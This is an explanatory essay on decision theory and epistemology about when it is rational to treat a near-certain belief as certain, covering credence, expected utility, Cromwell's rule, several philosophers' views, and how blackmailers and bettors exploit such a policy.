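# Acting as if a probability is one: when to treat a near-certain belief as certain, and what blackmail and other adversaries do to the policy

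## What does it mean to act as if a probability is one?

To act as if a probability is one is to choose as though something were certain while still thinking it could be false. People often do this without calculating probabilities, as when they set off for a shop assuming it is open or drive across a bridge assuming it will hold. The philosopher Dustin Locke contrasts such flat-out assumptions with careful probabilistic reasoning and asks when it is rational to rely on them. The subject belongs to decision theory (the study of rational choice) and epistemology (the study of knowledge and belief). It also belongs to game theory, which studies how people choose when they respond to one another, because an assumption that is safe on a walk to the shop may be harmful once someone else can profit from it.

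### Credence and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone with credence 0.6 in rain tomorrow should have credence 0.4 in no rain, because the credences of rival possibilities that cover every case must sum to 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology*, Bayesians study how credences should fit together and how they should change with new evidence.

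Credences guide choice through expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how strongly an agent prefers an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* entry uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Staying dry with the umbrella has utility 5, staying dry without it has utility 10, and getting wet has utility 0. If the walker's credence in rain is 0.6, leaving the umbrella at home has expected utility 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it has utility 5 whether or not it rains, so the walker should take it.

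Now suppose the forecast improves and her credence in a dry day rises to 0.9. Leaving the umbrella is worth 9, which beats 5. A walker who simply assumed a dry day would compare 10 with 5 and also leave it behind, so she would make the right choice without calculating the expected value. But suppose she is carrying the only copy of a manuscript, so that getting wet has utility −100. Leaving the umbrella is now worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1, and she ought to take it. A walker who assumes a dry day still compares 10 with 5 and leaves it behind, so the same assumption, at the same credence, now leads to the wrong choice.

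### Treating a proposition as certain

An agent treats a proposition p as certain, or rounds up, when her credence in p is below 1 but she chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on p. To do this, she rules out every possibility in which p is false, rescales her remaining credences so that they sum to 1, and calculates expected utilities as usual. Beddor's *Certainty in Action* defines acting as if p by the same formula. The agent rounds up only p. For example, a traveller who treats it as certain that the train runs today can still give a credence of 0.2 to its running late, and can plan around that.

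Beddor discusses a case, due to the philosopher Baron Reed, in which the two ways of choosing give different answers. Hugo, who knows his Roman history, is taking part in a study. He gets a jellybean for a right answer, a painful electric shock for a wrong one, and nothing if he stays silent. The first question is whether Caesar was born in 100 BC, and Hugo is nearly sure that he was. Suppose the jellybean has a value of 1, the shock has a value of −1,000, and Hugo's credence is 0.99. If he rounds his credence up to 1, he will answer, because answering gives 1 and silence gives 0. But once the 0.01 chance of a shock is included, the expected value of answering is 0.99 − 10, or about −9, so he should stay silent.

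The definition has to be about how the agent picks an act, because an agent can pick the act that would be best if something were certain without treating it as certain. In another of Beddor's examples, Mindy has credence 0.01 that it will snow tomorrow, and someone offers her a bet that pays $1,000,000 if it snows and costs her a penny if it does not. She should take the bet, and taking it is also the best act on the assumption that it will snow. But Mindy doesn't make that assumption. She takes the bet because a 1% chance of $1,000,000 is worth about $10,000.

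In *Belief*, Weatherson (2024) describes two baseball fans who make the same choice by different reasoning. Each can take one of two free bets. The first pays $50 if the Boston Red Sox win this year's World Series, and the second pays $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004. Sully takes it as given that the Red Sox won in 2004, sees that the second bet can't pay less than the first and could pay more, and picks it. Mack wonders whether the Red Sox won in 2005 instead, decides that 2004 is very likely right, and picks the same bet. An observer couldn't tell them apart from this choice, but different payoffs could lead them to choose differently, because only Mack's reasoning allows for the possibility that he has the year wrong.

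### High credence, the word "sure", and credence 1

An agent can have a credence above some threshold, say 0.99, without treating the proposition as certain. A woman with one ticket in a fair lottery of a million tickets has credence 0.999999 that it will lose. If she treated losing as certain, she would swap the ticket for a stick of gum, which most people would not do. There is also a logical difference. Someone who treats each of ten propositions as certain rules out every possibility in which any of them is false, and so treats all ten together as certain. But a person can have credence 0.9 in each of ten propositions that are jointly inconsistent, as Wedgwood points out in *Outright Belief*. In a fair ten-ticket lottery with exactly one winner, for example, each ticket has a 0.9 probability of losing, but they cannot all lose.

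What people say is a poor guide too. "Yes, I believe so" is a more cautious answer than a plain "yes", as Greco observes in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Probability 1*. The word "certain" raises a different problem. The philosopher Peter Unger argued that it works like "flat": nothing is flat if something else could be flatter, so hardly anything is really flat, or really certain. Beddor follows David Lewis in replying that Unger has quietly raised the standard. In an ordinary conversation, "it's certain that the car will start" can be true because nobody is considering the far-fetched ways it might not. Once someone brings up dreams or brains in vats, the same sentence becomes hard to assert. So a person can sincerely say "I'm sure the stove is off" and then go back to check.

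Confusing the policy with having credence 1 is the more serious mistake. Philosophers disagree about how to describe what people do here. Greco argues that someone who outright believes p, in the sense of taking it for granted in reasoning, does have credence 1 in p, because her credences cover only the possibilities she has not already set aside. Beddor holds that anyone who still has any doubt about p is relying not on p but on a related proposition such as "p is 99.99% likely". Wedgwood gives each agent two sets of credences. Her theoretical credences track how well the evidence supports a proposition, and she bases her decisions on her practical credences. The disagreement is partly about which number to call "credence". From here on, "credence" means the number that tracks the evidence. If we use the word in that sense, Wedgwood's picture fits the policy best, because an agent who rounds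 up has a practical credence of 1 and a somewhat lower theoretical credence.

### Why the credence itself should stay below 1

The gap between those two numbers matters because of what happens to a credence of exactly 1 or 0 when evidence arrives. Bayes' theorem gives the new credence in a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)]

If P(H) is 0, then P(not-H) is 1, so the numerator in Bayes' theorem is 0 and the denominator is P(E | not-H). As long as P(E | not-H) is above 0, P(H | E) is also 0. This 0 is then the starting point for the next piece of evidence, so later updates leave it at 0 too. If P(E | not-H) is also 0, the agent has seen something she had ruled out entirely, and she can't use the theorem to update because 0 divided by 0 is undefined. The same is true of credence 1 in p, which is credence 0 in not-p.

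Suppose a stranger has two fair coins and one with heads on both sides. He picks one and tosses it ten times, and it lands heads every time. An observer who began with credence 1/3 that it was the two-headed coin now has credence 0.998. Another, who began at 0, would still be at 0 after a thousand heads. This follows from how odds are updated, which is by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio (how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false). As Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out, odds of 0 : 1 multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio remain 0 : 1.

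The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name Cromwell's rule to the principle that nobody should give probability 1 to anything that logic cannot show to be true, or probability 0 to anything that logic cannot show to be false. *Cromwell's Law*, on the Cambridge website Understanding Uncertainty, traces the name to a letter Oliver Cromwell wrote in 1650. He was trying to persuade the Church of Scotland not to support the return of Charles II, and he asked its members to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. A probability of one in a million is enough, but someone who gives the claim probability 0 could not change their mind even if astronauts came home with samples of the cheese.

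The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further, arguing in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* that 0 and 1 should no more count as probabilities than infinity counts as a number. He converts probabilities into odds, P ÷ (1 − P), and then takes logarithms, measured in decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm). On this scale, evidence adds up. A proposition with probability 0.0001 sits at about −40 decibels, and evidence 100 times likelier if it is true than if it is false adds 20, which brings it to −20, or a probability of about 0.01. The scale also shows distances that ordinary probabilities hide. The step from 0.502 to 0.503 is about 0.02 decibels, while the step from 0.9999 to 0.99999 is about 10. A probability of 1 lies at plus infinity and 0 at minus infinity, so no finite amount of evidence can reach either.

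Yudkowsky presents this as a mathematical proposal and concedes that theorems which rely on all the possibilities summing to 1 would need new proofs. The argument could also be reversed, since 1 is a normal endpoint on the ordinary probability scale. But on either scale, no finite amount of evidence can completely remove a doubt that someone starts with.

Yudkowsky also drops Lindley's exemption for logic. In *Infinite Certainty*, he takes 99.99% confidence to mean that one could make 10,000 independent statements, each with equal confidence, and be wrong about once. He allows that "2 + 2 = 4" may deserve that much confidence, but doubts that "53 is a prime number" does. At 99.9999%, one could make a million such statements and be wrong about once. Making them would take roughly a year at one every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day.

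The rule has difficulties. A related formal principle, Regularity, requires a credence above 0 in every logically consistent proposition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the case for and against it. In its favour, an agent with credence 1 in p should be willing to pay a dollar for a ticket that returns a dollar if p is true. She cannot gain, and she loses the dollar if p is false. Against it, ordinary Bayesian updating violates Regularity whenever an agent learns something, because learning E lowers her credence in not-E to exactly 0. Defenders answer with a different updating rule, Jeffrey conditionalization, which need not lower any credence to 0. A harder case is a coin of unknown bias. If someone spreads her credence evenly over every bias from 0 to 1, then her credence that the bias is exactly 0.5 is 0, and it is hard to see what she has done wrong. But that case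 depends on dividing the possibilities infinitely finely, so it gives no one a reason to have credence 1 in a belief about a train, a date in a history book or a stranger's intentions.

The policy worth studying keeps the credence below 1 and rounds it to 1 only when choosing how to act. A driver with credence 0.999 that her brakes work can set off as if she were certain. If she then hears a squeal that is 50 times more likely to come from failing brakes than from working ones, her odds that they work drop from 999 to 1 to about 20 to 1. Her credence falls to about 0.95, and she can pull over. If her credence had been exactly 1, the squeal could not have lowered it.

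### Blackmail, commitment and the puzzle

Unlike brakes, people sometimes choose whether to harm someone based on what that person assumes. The main example here is blackmail, meaning a demand backed by a threat that the threatener would have no reason to make if the victim were sure to refuse. This definition is broader than the legal offence and covers kidnappers as well as people with compromising letters. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* describes the victim as facing two options, both worse for her than being left alone, and one of them better for the blackmailer.

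A commitment is a policy that someone fixes in advance and keeps to even when breaking it would benefit them in the case at hand. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, treats commitment as a tool for the threatener. Threats are hard to believe because carrying them out usually harms the threatener too. One way to make a threat believable is to bind oneself irrevocably to carrying it out. A victim can also try to commit herself never to pay.

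Anyone who can choose the bet can exploit an agent who rounds up. Weatherson (2024), in *Rationality*, imagines Coraline, who has read in a reliable book that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415. A bet on that date will win her $1 if the book is right and cost her a billion dollars if it is wrong. Coraline accepts, but only because she has convinced herself that the possible loss is $10. An agent who rounded up whatever the stakes would accept even knowing the true loss. At credence 0.99999, the bet still has an expected loss of about $10,000, and whoever offers it can keep offering more like it.

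An agent who refuses to round can also be exploited, by anyone who can choose the threat. Suppose a man demands $50 and threatens harm that the victim values at $1 million, and she has credence 1 in 10,000 that he would go through with it. Her expected loss from refusing is $100, so she pays. If she had treated the threat as certainly empty, she would have kept her money. He can easily name a larger harm next time, and she will pay more unless her credence falls as fast as his figure grows. In Pascal's mugging, the extreme version, the sum is so large that almost any credence above 0 seems to justify paying. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* gives an example in which a stranger promises $1 billion tomorrow for a wallet holding $1. The puzzle is whether any rule for when to round can protect an agent from both the person offering Coraline's bet and the man demanding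 $50.

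## Why would a rational agent treat an uncertain belief as certain?

The walker with the umbrella and Hugo with his jellybean had nothing to gain by rounding up. Whenever it changed the choice they would have made by maximizing expected utility, it made that choice worse. So an agent who could always work out expected utilities seems to have no reason to round up, at least when nobody is threatening her. Philosophers who defend rounding up usually start from the fact that nobody can always do this calculation.

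### Too many possibilities

Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, describe Renzo, who has twenty minutes to return a DVD or pay a $5 fine. The Canal Street Express costs $3 and gets him there in time. The Broadway train costs $2 but has a 50% chance of skipping his stop, in which case he also pays the fine. It would cost him 0.5 × $2 + 0.5 × $7 = $4.50 on average, so he takes the express.

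Renzo has already treated several uncertain things as certain. He has ignored the chance that the Broadway fare has gone up, that the train will reach his stop too late, or that someone will rob him on the way. Suppose he considers one more possibility, a 1 in 10,000 chance that the scanner rejects his ticket and he has to buy another. His table of outcomes grows from two columns to four, and the expected costs become $3.0003 and $4.5002. Each further yes-or-no possibility doubles the columns again, so twenty such possibilities in all would give him about two million columns, too many to work through before the shop closed. The statistician Leonard Savage, who set out decision theory in tables of this kind, accepted that people have to treat uncertain consequences as sure ones.

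Ross and Schroeder argue that Renzo can't always check first which possibilities are safe to ignore. If the check itself ignores some possibilities, he has to check whether those are safe to ignore too, and so on without end. If it ignores none, it is as unmanageable as the original calculation. At some point he has to leave possibilities out without having thought about whether to. Ross and Schroeder conclude that people have automatic dispositions to treat some uncertain propositions as true.

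These dispositions would be dangerous if nothing could override them. Suppose Hannah has told Sarah that the sandwich on the left is peanut butter and the one on the right is almond butter. When a friend with no allergies asks for almond butter, Sarah can hand over the one on the right. When her nephew, who has a severe peanut allergy, asks for a sandwich, she gives him the tuna from the middle. He would slightly prefer almond butter, but she can recognise only the tuna by sight. Her evidence about the sandwich on the right is the same in both cases. On Ross and Schroeder's account, outright belief involves a default disposition to treat something as true, which can give way when the harm from a mistake is obvious.

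They also suggest that a set of beliefs is rational only to the extent that the rules behind it strike the best balance between saving thought and reaching good decisions. Renzo's habit of ignoring faulty scanners easily meets this standard, since counting them changed each figure by no more than three hundredths of a cent. Philosophers disagree about whether the nephew's allergy changes what Sarah may believe or only what she may do. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, accept that practical factors can shift a kind of threshold for belief, but not in the way most defenders of the idea have supposed.

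An agent who treats a belief as certain by default has to be able to stop at the right moment. Weatherson, borrowing from Dan Sperber and his colleagues, calls this skill vigilance. It has to work without conscious reasoning, because asking whether to drop a belief already calls it into doubt. As an example of how vigilance can fail, Weatherson imagines someone who is normally careful about long odds but thinks of Dr Evil whenever she hears "one billion dollars", so she misses the danger when exactly that sum is at stake. An opponent can exploit the same weakness by distracting her or keeping the stakes from looking large.

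Richard Holton reaches a similar view by comparing belief with intention, in a passage that Greco quotes. People settle on plans because keeping every option open would take too much time and make it hard to coordinate with anyone. Holton thinks they settle on beliefs for much the same reasons. A creature with a better memory might assign 0.25 to each of four incompatible outcomes, but people who tried to do this for everything would risk being overwhelmed. He concludes that we don't need credences at all. Greco disagrees, because outright beliefs often leave a decision open. Someone who has ruled out everything except rain and sunshine still has to decide whether to take an umbrella, and a forecast of a 40% chance of rain will help her. MacFarlane's view is almost the opposite of Holton's. He thinks that we need credences to explain rational behaviour, and that the role of belief is to track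 what someone would accept as a reason.

Harsanyi, a Bayesian, also argued in *Bayesian decision theory, subjective and objective probabilities, and acceptance of empirical hypotheses* (1983) that decision theory needs an account of when to accept an empirical hypothesis tentatively. The subtitle of his *Acceptance of empirical statements* (1985) describes it as a Bayesian theory "without cognitive utilities". Cognitive utilities are values placed on believing truths for their own sake.

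### An argument from the definition of expected value

If the only trouble were the time that calculation takes, a fast enough agent could stop rounding up. Wedgwood has an argument that would apply to her as well, provided that her mind was finite. It runs as follows:

1. A rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected value, which she works out over a set of "states of nature". Each state is outside her control and is detailed enough to fix how good each of her acts would be.
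2. The calculation requires her to treat these states as a partition, which means being certain that exactly one of them obtains.
3. A finite agent has attitudes to only finitely many propositions. The claim that one of the states on her list obtains is not a truth of logic, and she has less justification for it than she has for 1 + 1 = 2.
4. So she must treat as certain a proposition for which she lacks the highest possible justification.

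Wedgwood's example is a choice between the bus and the train from London to Oxford. He considers two states. In light traffic the bus takes about an hour and a half, and in heavy traffic it takes at least two hours. He has left out the possibility that the bus crashes and never reaches Oxford. He could add it, but he would still have left out a hijacking, and there will always be something he hasn't thought of. The same problem arises with the acts, because he treats it as certain that he can catch the bus if he chooses to, though he might be paralysed before he reaches the stop.

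The obvious reply, adding a final state called "something else happens", fails on Wedgwood's definition of a state, because a state must fix how good taking the bus would be and this one does not. The reply does better under evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey developed and which can calculate expected value over any partition. Wedgwood assumes that this theory is false, so his argument does not apply to someone who accepts it. Even so, Jeffrey's agent would have to put a value on "something else" by averaging over disasters she has never considered. In practice, she would have to guess that value and then take the guess for granted.

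Lance (1995) had already argued for a similar conclusion. He held that nobody can define a rational strategy in Bayesian terms without presupposing some empirical claims that the agent either accepts or gives probability 1. If arguments like these succeed, every decision involves rounding some probability up to one. They don't show that any particular proposition is safe to round up, so a blackmail victim would need a separate reason to treat a threat as empty.

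Greco doubts that the ideal of a perfect reasoner who never rounds up makes sense. Someone who sees rounding up as a defect that finite agents can't avoid is comparing them with this ideal. A reasoner who never ruled anything out would never have to let anything back in, so she would need to start with every possible hypothesis in mind. But scientists come up with theories that nobody had considered before, and there may be no complete set of theories. Greco leaves that question open, and argues that we can ask how limited people should reason without first settling what an unlimited mind would do.

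### Is rounding up incoherent?

Even if agents can't avoid rounding up, doing so may lead them to contradict themselves. Suppose a traveller has credence 0.9 in p, the proposition that her train is running today, and treats p as certain. Let q be the proposition that this train will get her to Oxford by noon, which has probability 0.99 if p is true. How confident should she be in q when she plans her day?

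In Wedgwood's example, the agent's credence in q should be 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, since the train can't arrive if it isn't running. But she is planning on the assumption that it is running (p), and given p, the probability of q is 0.99. It would be strange for her to plan with 0.891. She treats it as certain that at least one train is running today, because this follows from p and so has probability 1 given p. The probability of q given p is only 0.01 lower, yet her confidence would fall from 1 to 0.891. So she should plan with 0.99. But then she seems to have two different degrees of confidence in q, and to treat p as both certain and uncertain. Wedgwood traces the lottery paradox to the same conflict.

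Wedgwood answers that she has two credences, a theoretical one of 0.891 and a practical one of 0.99. They don't conflict, because only the practical one goes into her plans. She can have several sets of practical credences at once if she is making several decisions. He defines an outright belief in p as a stable disposition to have a practical credence of 1 in p for all normal practical purposes.

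The word "normal" matters when someone offers her a bet. Greco imagines a person who sees 9:55 on a computer clock and is asked to stake her life on the time for the chance to win a penny. On Wedgwood's account, the offer doesn't change her theoretical credence, as long as it isn't itself evidence about the time. But her practical credence, which was 1 for catching a train, falls below 1 for deciding about the bet. She can refuse and still truthfully say that she believes it is 9:55. Wedgwood thinks she needs theoretical credences to make this shift, because a practical credence of 1 leaves no room for the risk of error and so can't prompt her to reconsider unless something else in her mind has already registered the doubt.

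How far may practical credences depart from theoretical ones? Wedgwood rejects the idea that an agent should have whichever practical credences would lead to the best choices. A householder may budget as if repairs to the roof will cost at least $25,000 while being almost certain that they will cost less, but she doesn't believe the higher figure. He proposes instead that practical credences should aim at the truth, with the stakes determining how heavily errors of different sizes count. One such penalty is the distance between the credence and the truth (1 for a true proposition, 0 for a false one), raised to some power n. An agent with theoretical credence t then picks the practical credence c that minimises the expected penalty:

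t × (1 − c)^n + (1 − t) × c^n

For a single proposition and any n above 1, setting the derivative to zero gives

c ÷ (1 − c) = [t ÷ (1 − t)]^(1 ÷ (n − 1))

If n is 2, the two credences are the same. If t is 0.9, then n = 3 gives a more cautious practical credence of 0.75, while n = 1.5 gives about 0.988 and n = 1.1 gives about 0.9999999997. Wedgwood thinks that most practical situations call for an n between 1 and 2. But for any n above 1, the practical credence reaches 1 only if the theoretical credence is already 1. Wedgwood does not discuss this difficulty, although his argument about the bus and the train needs practical certainty. With t = 0.9 and n = 1.1, the remaining doubt is about 3 in 10 billion, which is too small to affect most decisions, but an agent who keeps it still has to include it in the calculation.

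### Credence 1 in a context

Greco and Roger Clarke propose that a person has only one set of credences, which changes with the situation. In *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* (2013), Clarke argues that outright belief is credence 1, and that a person's credences depend partly on which possibilities she is taking seriously. "Credence" in this sense is closer to Wedgwood's practical credence than to the number that tracks the evidence. When someone offers her the bet on the clock, she starts to take seriously the possibility that the clock is wrong. Her credence that it is right falls below 1, so she no longer has the outright belief and refuses the bet.

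It may seem suspicious that a belief disappears just when someone is asked to bet on it. Greco replies that the same thing happens in conversation. People who agree that a die can only land on one of its six faces may stop taking this for granted when a stranger offers them a bad enough bet on it, even if they have learned nothing new about dice. Greco also allows a less drastic description: for most purposes the person believed all along that it was 9:55, but she never believed it for the purpose of betting her life. This is close to what Wedgwood says about normal purposes.

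Greco and Wedgwood still disagree about theoretical credences. Greco can't see the point of keeping track of how well the evidence supports p if the result is systematically irrelevant to planning. As it stands, this objection overlooks the job Wedgwood gives these credences, which is to guide the agent when the stakes change. But Greco has a related objection that is harder to answer. Suppose a friend tells you that a party starts at 8, and you take her word for it. Later you remember that it is a surprise party, so you check the invitation. For Greco, your credence that it starts at 8 rose to 1 and then fell. If your credence stayed below 1 throughout, you can't have updated on the fact that the party starts at 8. Perhaps you updated on the fact that she said so, but with enough at stake you might doubt that you heard her correctly. You would have to keep all these possibilities open and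 adjust their probabilities whenever you learned something. If people's minds are too limited to deliberate this way, they are presumably too limited to update this way too.

Wedgwood can answer part of this. On his view, theoretical credences have gaps, so a traveller can be slightly less than certain that the traffic will be either light or heavy without having any attitude to hijackings. But he still has to explain how she updates these credences. Greco has to explain what determines a possibility's probability when it returns. For example, if the clock's being wrong had no probability at all a moment ago, he needs to explain why it should now have a probability of 0.001 rather than 0.3.

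Clarke's formal framework includes both the local credences that a person has in a context and a global credence function over the whole space of possibilities, which governs how her local credences change when the context does. Keefe (2024), in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, uses this global function to challenge the claim that her credence is 1. Someone who believes that Strasbourg is in France doesn't regard it as fair to stake everything she owns against £1 on the question, even if nobody has offered her the bet. Keefe argues that her attitude to those odds is already part of her state of mind. If so, the global credence is the better candidate for her actual credence, and it is below 1 even before anyone offers her the bet.

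Keefe also doubts that anyone can say precisely which possibilities are live. If they are only the ones a person is consciously thinking about, there are far too few. If they include the ones she would consider when asked, these are hard to separate from the ones the question itself introduces. In any case, confidence doesn't always depend on how many possibilities someone takes seriously. An optimist and a pessimist can have the same possibilities in mind and differ in how much the bad one bothers them. An author who goes through the ways a claim might be false can end up more confident of it. Keefe concludes that belief has a vague boundary somewhere below certainty, as "tall" has a vague boundary among heights.

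These objections count against identifying belief with credence 1, but not against rounding up. Someone whose credence in p is below 1 in every context can still ignore the possibility of not-p in a particular calculation. A more recent exchange, *Are Credences Different From Beliefs?* (2024), suggests that some of the dispute is about models. Clarke's opening essay compares beliefs to circles and credences to ellipses, making belief a special case of credence. Julia Staffel replies that we need to distinguish mental states from the models that represent them. If she is right, a credence of 1 in a model of someone's reasoning need not mean the person has no doubts.

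Weatherson raises a different problem, that even credence 1 does not guarantee outright belief. In a case that goes back to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads twice, speeding up so that even infinitely many tosses would take a finite time. The probability that at least one toss lands heads is 1, and so is the probability that at least one toss after the first does. But the first proposition is the better bet, because it is true whenever the second is and also if only the first toss lands heads. A person who believed the second outright would have no reason to prefer either bet. Greco accepts this for infinite cases, and claims only that outright belief requires credence 1.

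### Relying only on what is certain

Beddor asks when an agent is entitled to take p for granted. Many philosophers say that she must know p. Beddor thinks that p must also be epistemically certain for her, which means that her evidence entitles her to the highest degree of confidence in it. For example, we might criticise a doctor for using a needle that wasn't certain to be sterile, even if she knew it was sterile.

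Beddor adapts a case from Blake Roeber in which, unlike in the doctor's case, almost nothing is at stake. In a survey, you have to pick one true statement from each pair, and you win a keychain if you get at least half of them right. One pair consists of "Boethius wrote *The Consolation of Philosophy*" and "Either 1 = 1 or Boethius wrote *The Consolation of Philosophy*". You know that both are true, but you should pick the second, since it can't be false. According to Beddor, comparing the two makes you notice that the second is more certain. This raises the standard for calling anything certain, and the first statement no longer meets it.

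Standards also rise when more is at stake or when someone brings up a way of being wrong. A driver on her way to a shop may assume that it is open. If she asks herself whether it might have closed early, she may no longer assume this, but she can still rely on its being very likely open. Usually she will make the same choice, but if it would now be better to phone first, she should. Beddor's norm treats the bet on the clock the same way. The offer of the bet raises the standard, so the person relies only on "it is very probably 9:55" and refuses it.

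Taken strictly, the norm forbids rounding up, since an agent who still has doubts about p is not entitled to rely on it. In practice it allows much the same behaviour, because her doubts don't count in an ordinary context. But it offers little guidance about moderate bets. Beddor suggests several ways practical matters might raise the standard and doesn't choose between them, so the norm doesn't specify how bad the odds must be before she has to start calculating. It also matters who raises the possibilities. A driver who wonders about closing times loses at most the time it takes to make a phone call, but a blackmailer may mention a remote possibility precisely because it will make the victim pay.

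Beddor does not call this demanding state belief. People say things like "I believe the flight leaves from Terminal A, but we should check", which suggests that ordinary belief is weaker. Clarke disputes this linguistic evidence in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*. What we call the state doesn't settle when to act on it.

### Forgotten probabilities

Memory gives people another reason to treat a belief as more probable than the evidence they remember justifies. Pruss (2022), in *It can be rational to act as if one's beliefs were more likely true…*, imagines someone who weighs the evidence for a proposition, stores it as a belief if its probability is at least 0.95, and then forgets the number. Years later, she needs to use one of these beliefs and must decide what probability to give it.

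The average probability of her filed beliefs must be higher than 0.95, because that is the lowest probability any of them had when she filed it, and others had 0.97 or 0.999999. If they were spread evenly between 0.95 and 1, the average would be 0.975. Pruss expects fewer propositions at the higher probabilities, which would make it somewhat lower. She should therefore act as if a filed belief were a little more probable than her threshold, but this doesn't justify treating it as certain. At 0.97, for example, she should accept a bet that pays $1 if she is right only if she stands to lose less than about $32 if she is wrong.

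Pruss considers the objection that the agent may have misjudged the evidence, and replies that we can ignore such errors unless overestimates are more common than underestimates, or the reverse. But if propositions become rarer as their probabilities rise, as he assumes, more propositions lie just below the 0.95 threshold than just above it. Errors of equal size in both directions will then move more propositions above the threshold than below it. The agent's stored beliefs will contain more overestimates than underestimates, so she should use a lower figure than Pruss's reasoning suggests.

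The average also applies only to a belief she comes across at random. Wedgwood makes a similar assumption when he says that a bet need not change the evidence for p, since he supposes the agent knows that p was chosen at random. Someone who wants to win her money won't choose at random. At 0.97, a bet that pays her $1 if the belief is true and costs her $25 if it is false is worth 22 cents to her on average. If the person offering it has picked a belief she filed at 0.95, the same bet loses her 30 cents on average.

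## What does it cost to treat a near-certain belief as certain?

Treating a near-certain belief as certain leaves an agent worse off only when her small doubt would have changed her choice. How much worse off depends on the size of the doubt and on how her possible loss from ignoring it compares with her possible gain.

### The break-even point

Let ε be the probability that p is false. Compare the act that is best if p is true with some more cautious act. If p is true, the bolder act is better by g, and if p is false it is worse by L. Its expected advantage is then (1 − ε)g − εL, so rounding up picks the wrong act exactly when

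εL > (1 − ε)g

The agent's expected loss in that case is εL − (1 − ε)g. Dividing both sides of the condition by εg gives L ÷ g > (1 − ε) ÷ ε, where the right-hand side is the odds in favour of p. Someone who thinks p is 9,999 times as likely to be true as false can ignore her doubt unless she stands to lose more than 9,999 times what she stands to gain.

With ε = 0.0001 and g = 1, for example, the break-even point is L = 9,999. If L is only 1,000, the bolder act is ahead by 0.9999 − 0.1, or about 0.90. If L is 1,000,000, it is behind by 100 − 0.9999, or about 99. The bolder act can never be ahead by more than 1, however small L is, but it can fall behind by any amount as L grows. Even when the bolder act is ahead by 0.90, rounding the probability up to one only spares the agent the calculation, since she would have chosen the same act after doing it.

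The same condition, solved for ε, gives the largest doubt she can afford to ignore, which is g ÷ (g + L). The walker with the umbrella and Hugo with his jellybean come out like this:

| Decision | g | L | Largest doubt she or he can ignore | Actual doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Leave the umbrella while carrying the manuscript | 5 | 105 | about 0.045 | 0.1 |
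| Answer the question about Caesar | 1 | 1,000 | about 0.001 | 0.01 |

Greco's person with the computer clock can tolerate only a far smaller chance of error. If she values her life at $10 million, she should stake it for a penny only if the chance that the clock is wrong is below one in a billion.

Sometimes even the smallest doubt should affect a decision. Wedgwood points to decisions in which the options are equally good if p is true but very different if p is false. For example, two hotel rooms might cost the same and differ only in that one has a smoke alarm. A guest who treats it as certain that there will be no fire has no reason to prefer either room, though even the slightest chance of fire is a reason to choose the one with the alarm.

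The cautious act may also be to check whether p is true. Suppose checking lowers the agent's payoff by v. Compared with checking first, going straight ahead saves v if p is true and loses L − v if p is false. By the break-even condition, checking is better whenever v is less than εL. With ε = 0.0001 and L = 1,000, a check is worth making if it lowers the payoff by less than 0.1. An agent who treats p as certain will never make such a check, so rounding up can leave the agent worse off even when L is far below 9,999.

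### Practical certainty

Locke defends an answer of this kind in *Practical Certainty*. On his view, an agent may assume p when p is practically certain, meaning that its probability falls short of certainty only in ways irrelevant to her decision. He rejects the proposals that she must know p or be justified in believing she knows it. The break-even condition is a natural way to make his idea exact. On that condition, p is practically certain for a decision if ε is too small to change which available act is best. A dry day can then be practically certain for a walker with an empty bag but not for one carrying a manuscript, even if both have read the same forecast.

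On this reading, some beliefs that nobody would call certain count as practically certain. The walker with the empty bag should leave her umbrella behind whenever her credence in a dry day is above 0.5, so a dry day would count as practically certain even at 0.51. I don't think this is a reason to reject the definition, but it shows that what counts as practically certain depends heavily on which acts are on the list.

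The walker's credence matters again once she can also look up a better forecast. A reliable forecast would be worth up to 2.45 to her at a credence of 0.51, and 0.005 at 0.999. Most real decisions include some way of checking or hedging, so a belief at 0.51 will seldom be practically certain.

Whether p is practically certain for an agent depends on her evidence and on what is at stake, and she can meet this condition without having worked out that she does. A driver who sets off without thinking about her brakes may easily meet it. If an agent had to do the calculation to find out that she may skip it, practical certainty would save her no work, and she would face the regress that Ross and Schroeder described.

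She can also make a rougher comparison. If p is at least 10,000 times as likely to be true as false, and a mistake would be about 100 times as bad as the gain is good, she has a factor of 100 to spare and needn't work out either figure exactly. For Renzo, twenty comparisons like this would replace a table of two million columns. But he has only twenty minutes to return the DVD, which is too little time for twenty comparisons, and he can't make a comparison for a possibility that hasn't occurred to him. So Locke's condition works better as a standard for judging whether someone was right to assume p than as a procedure for her to follow. She needs habits that usually keep her within it.

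Those habits need some margin, because people misjudge small probabilities. Suppose an agent puts ε at 0.0001 when her evidence supports 0.001. She thinks her break-even point is 9,999, but it is 999. If g is 1 and L is 5,000, she thinks the bolder act is better by about 0.5, when it is actually worse by about 4.

### From one decision to a policy

Rounding a near-certain probability up to one is a habit that applies to many decisions, so its average effect matters. It is a good policy if the expected loss, averaged over all the decisions the agent faces, is smaller than the value of the thinking it saves her.

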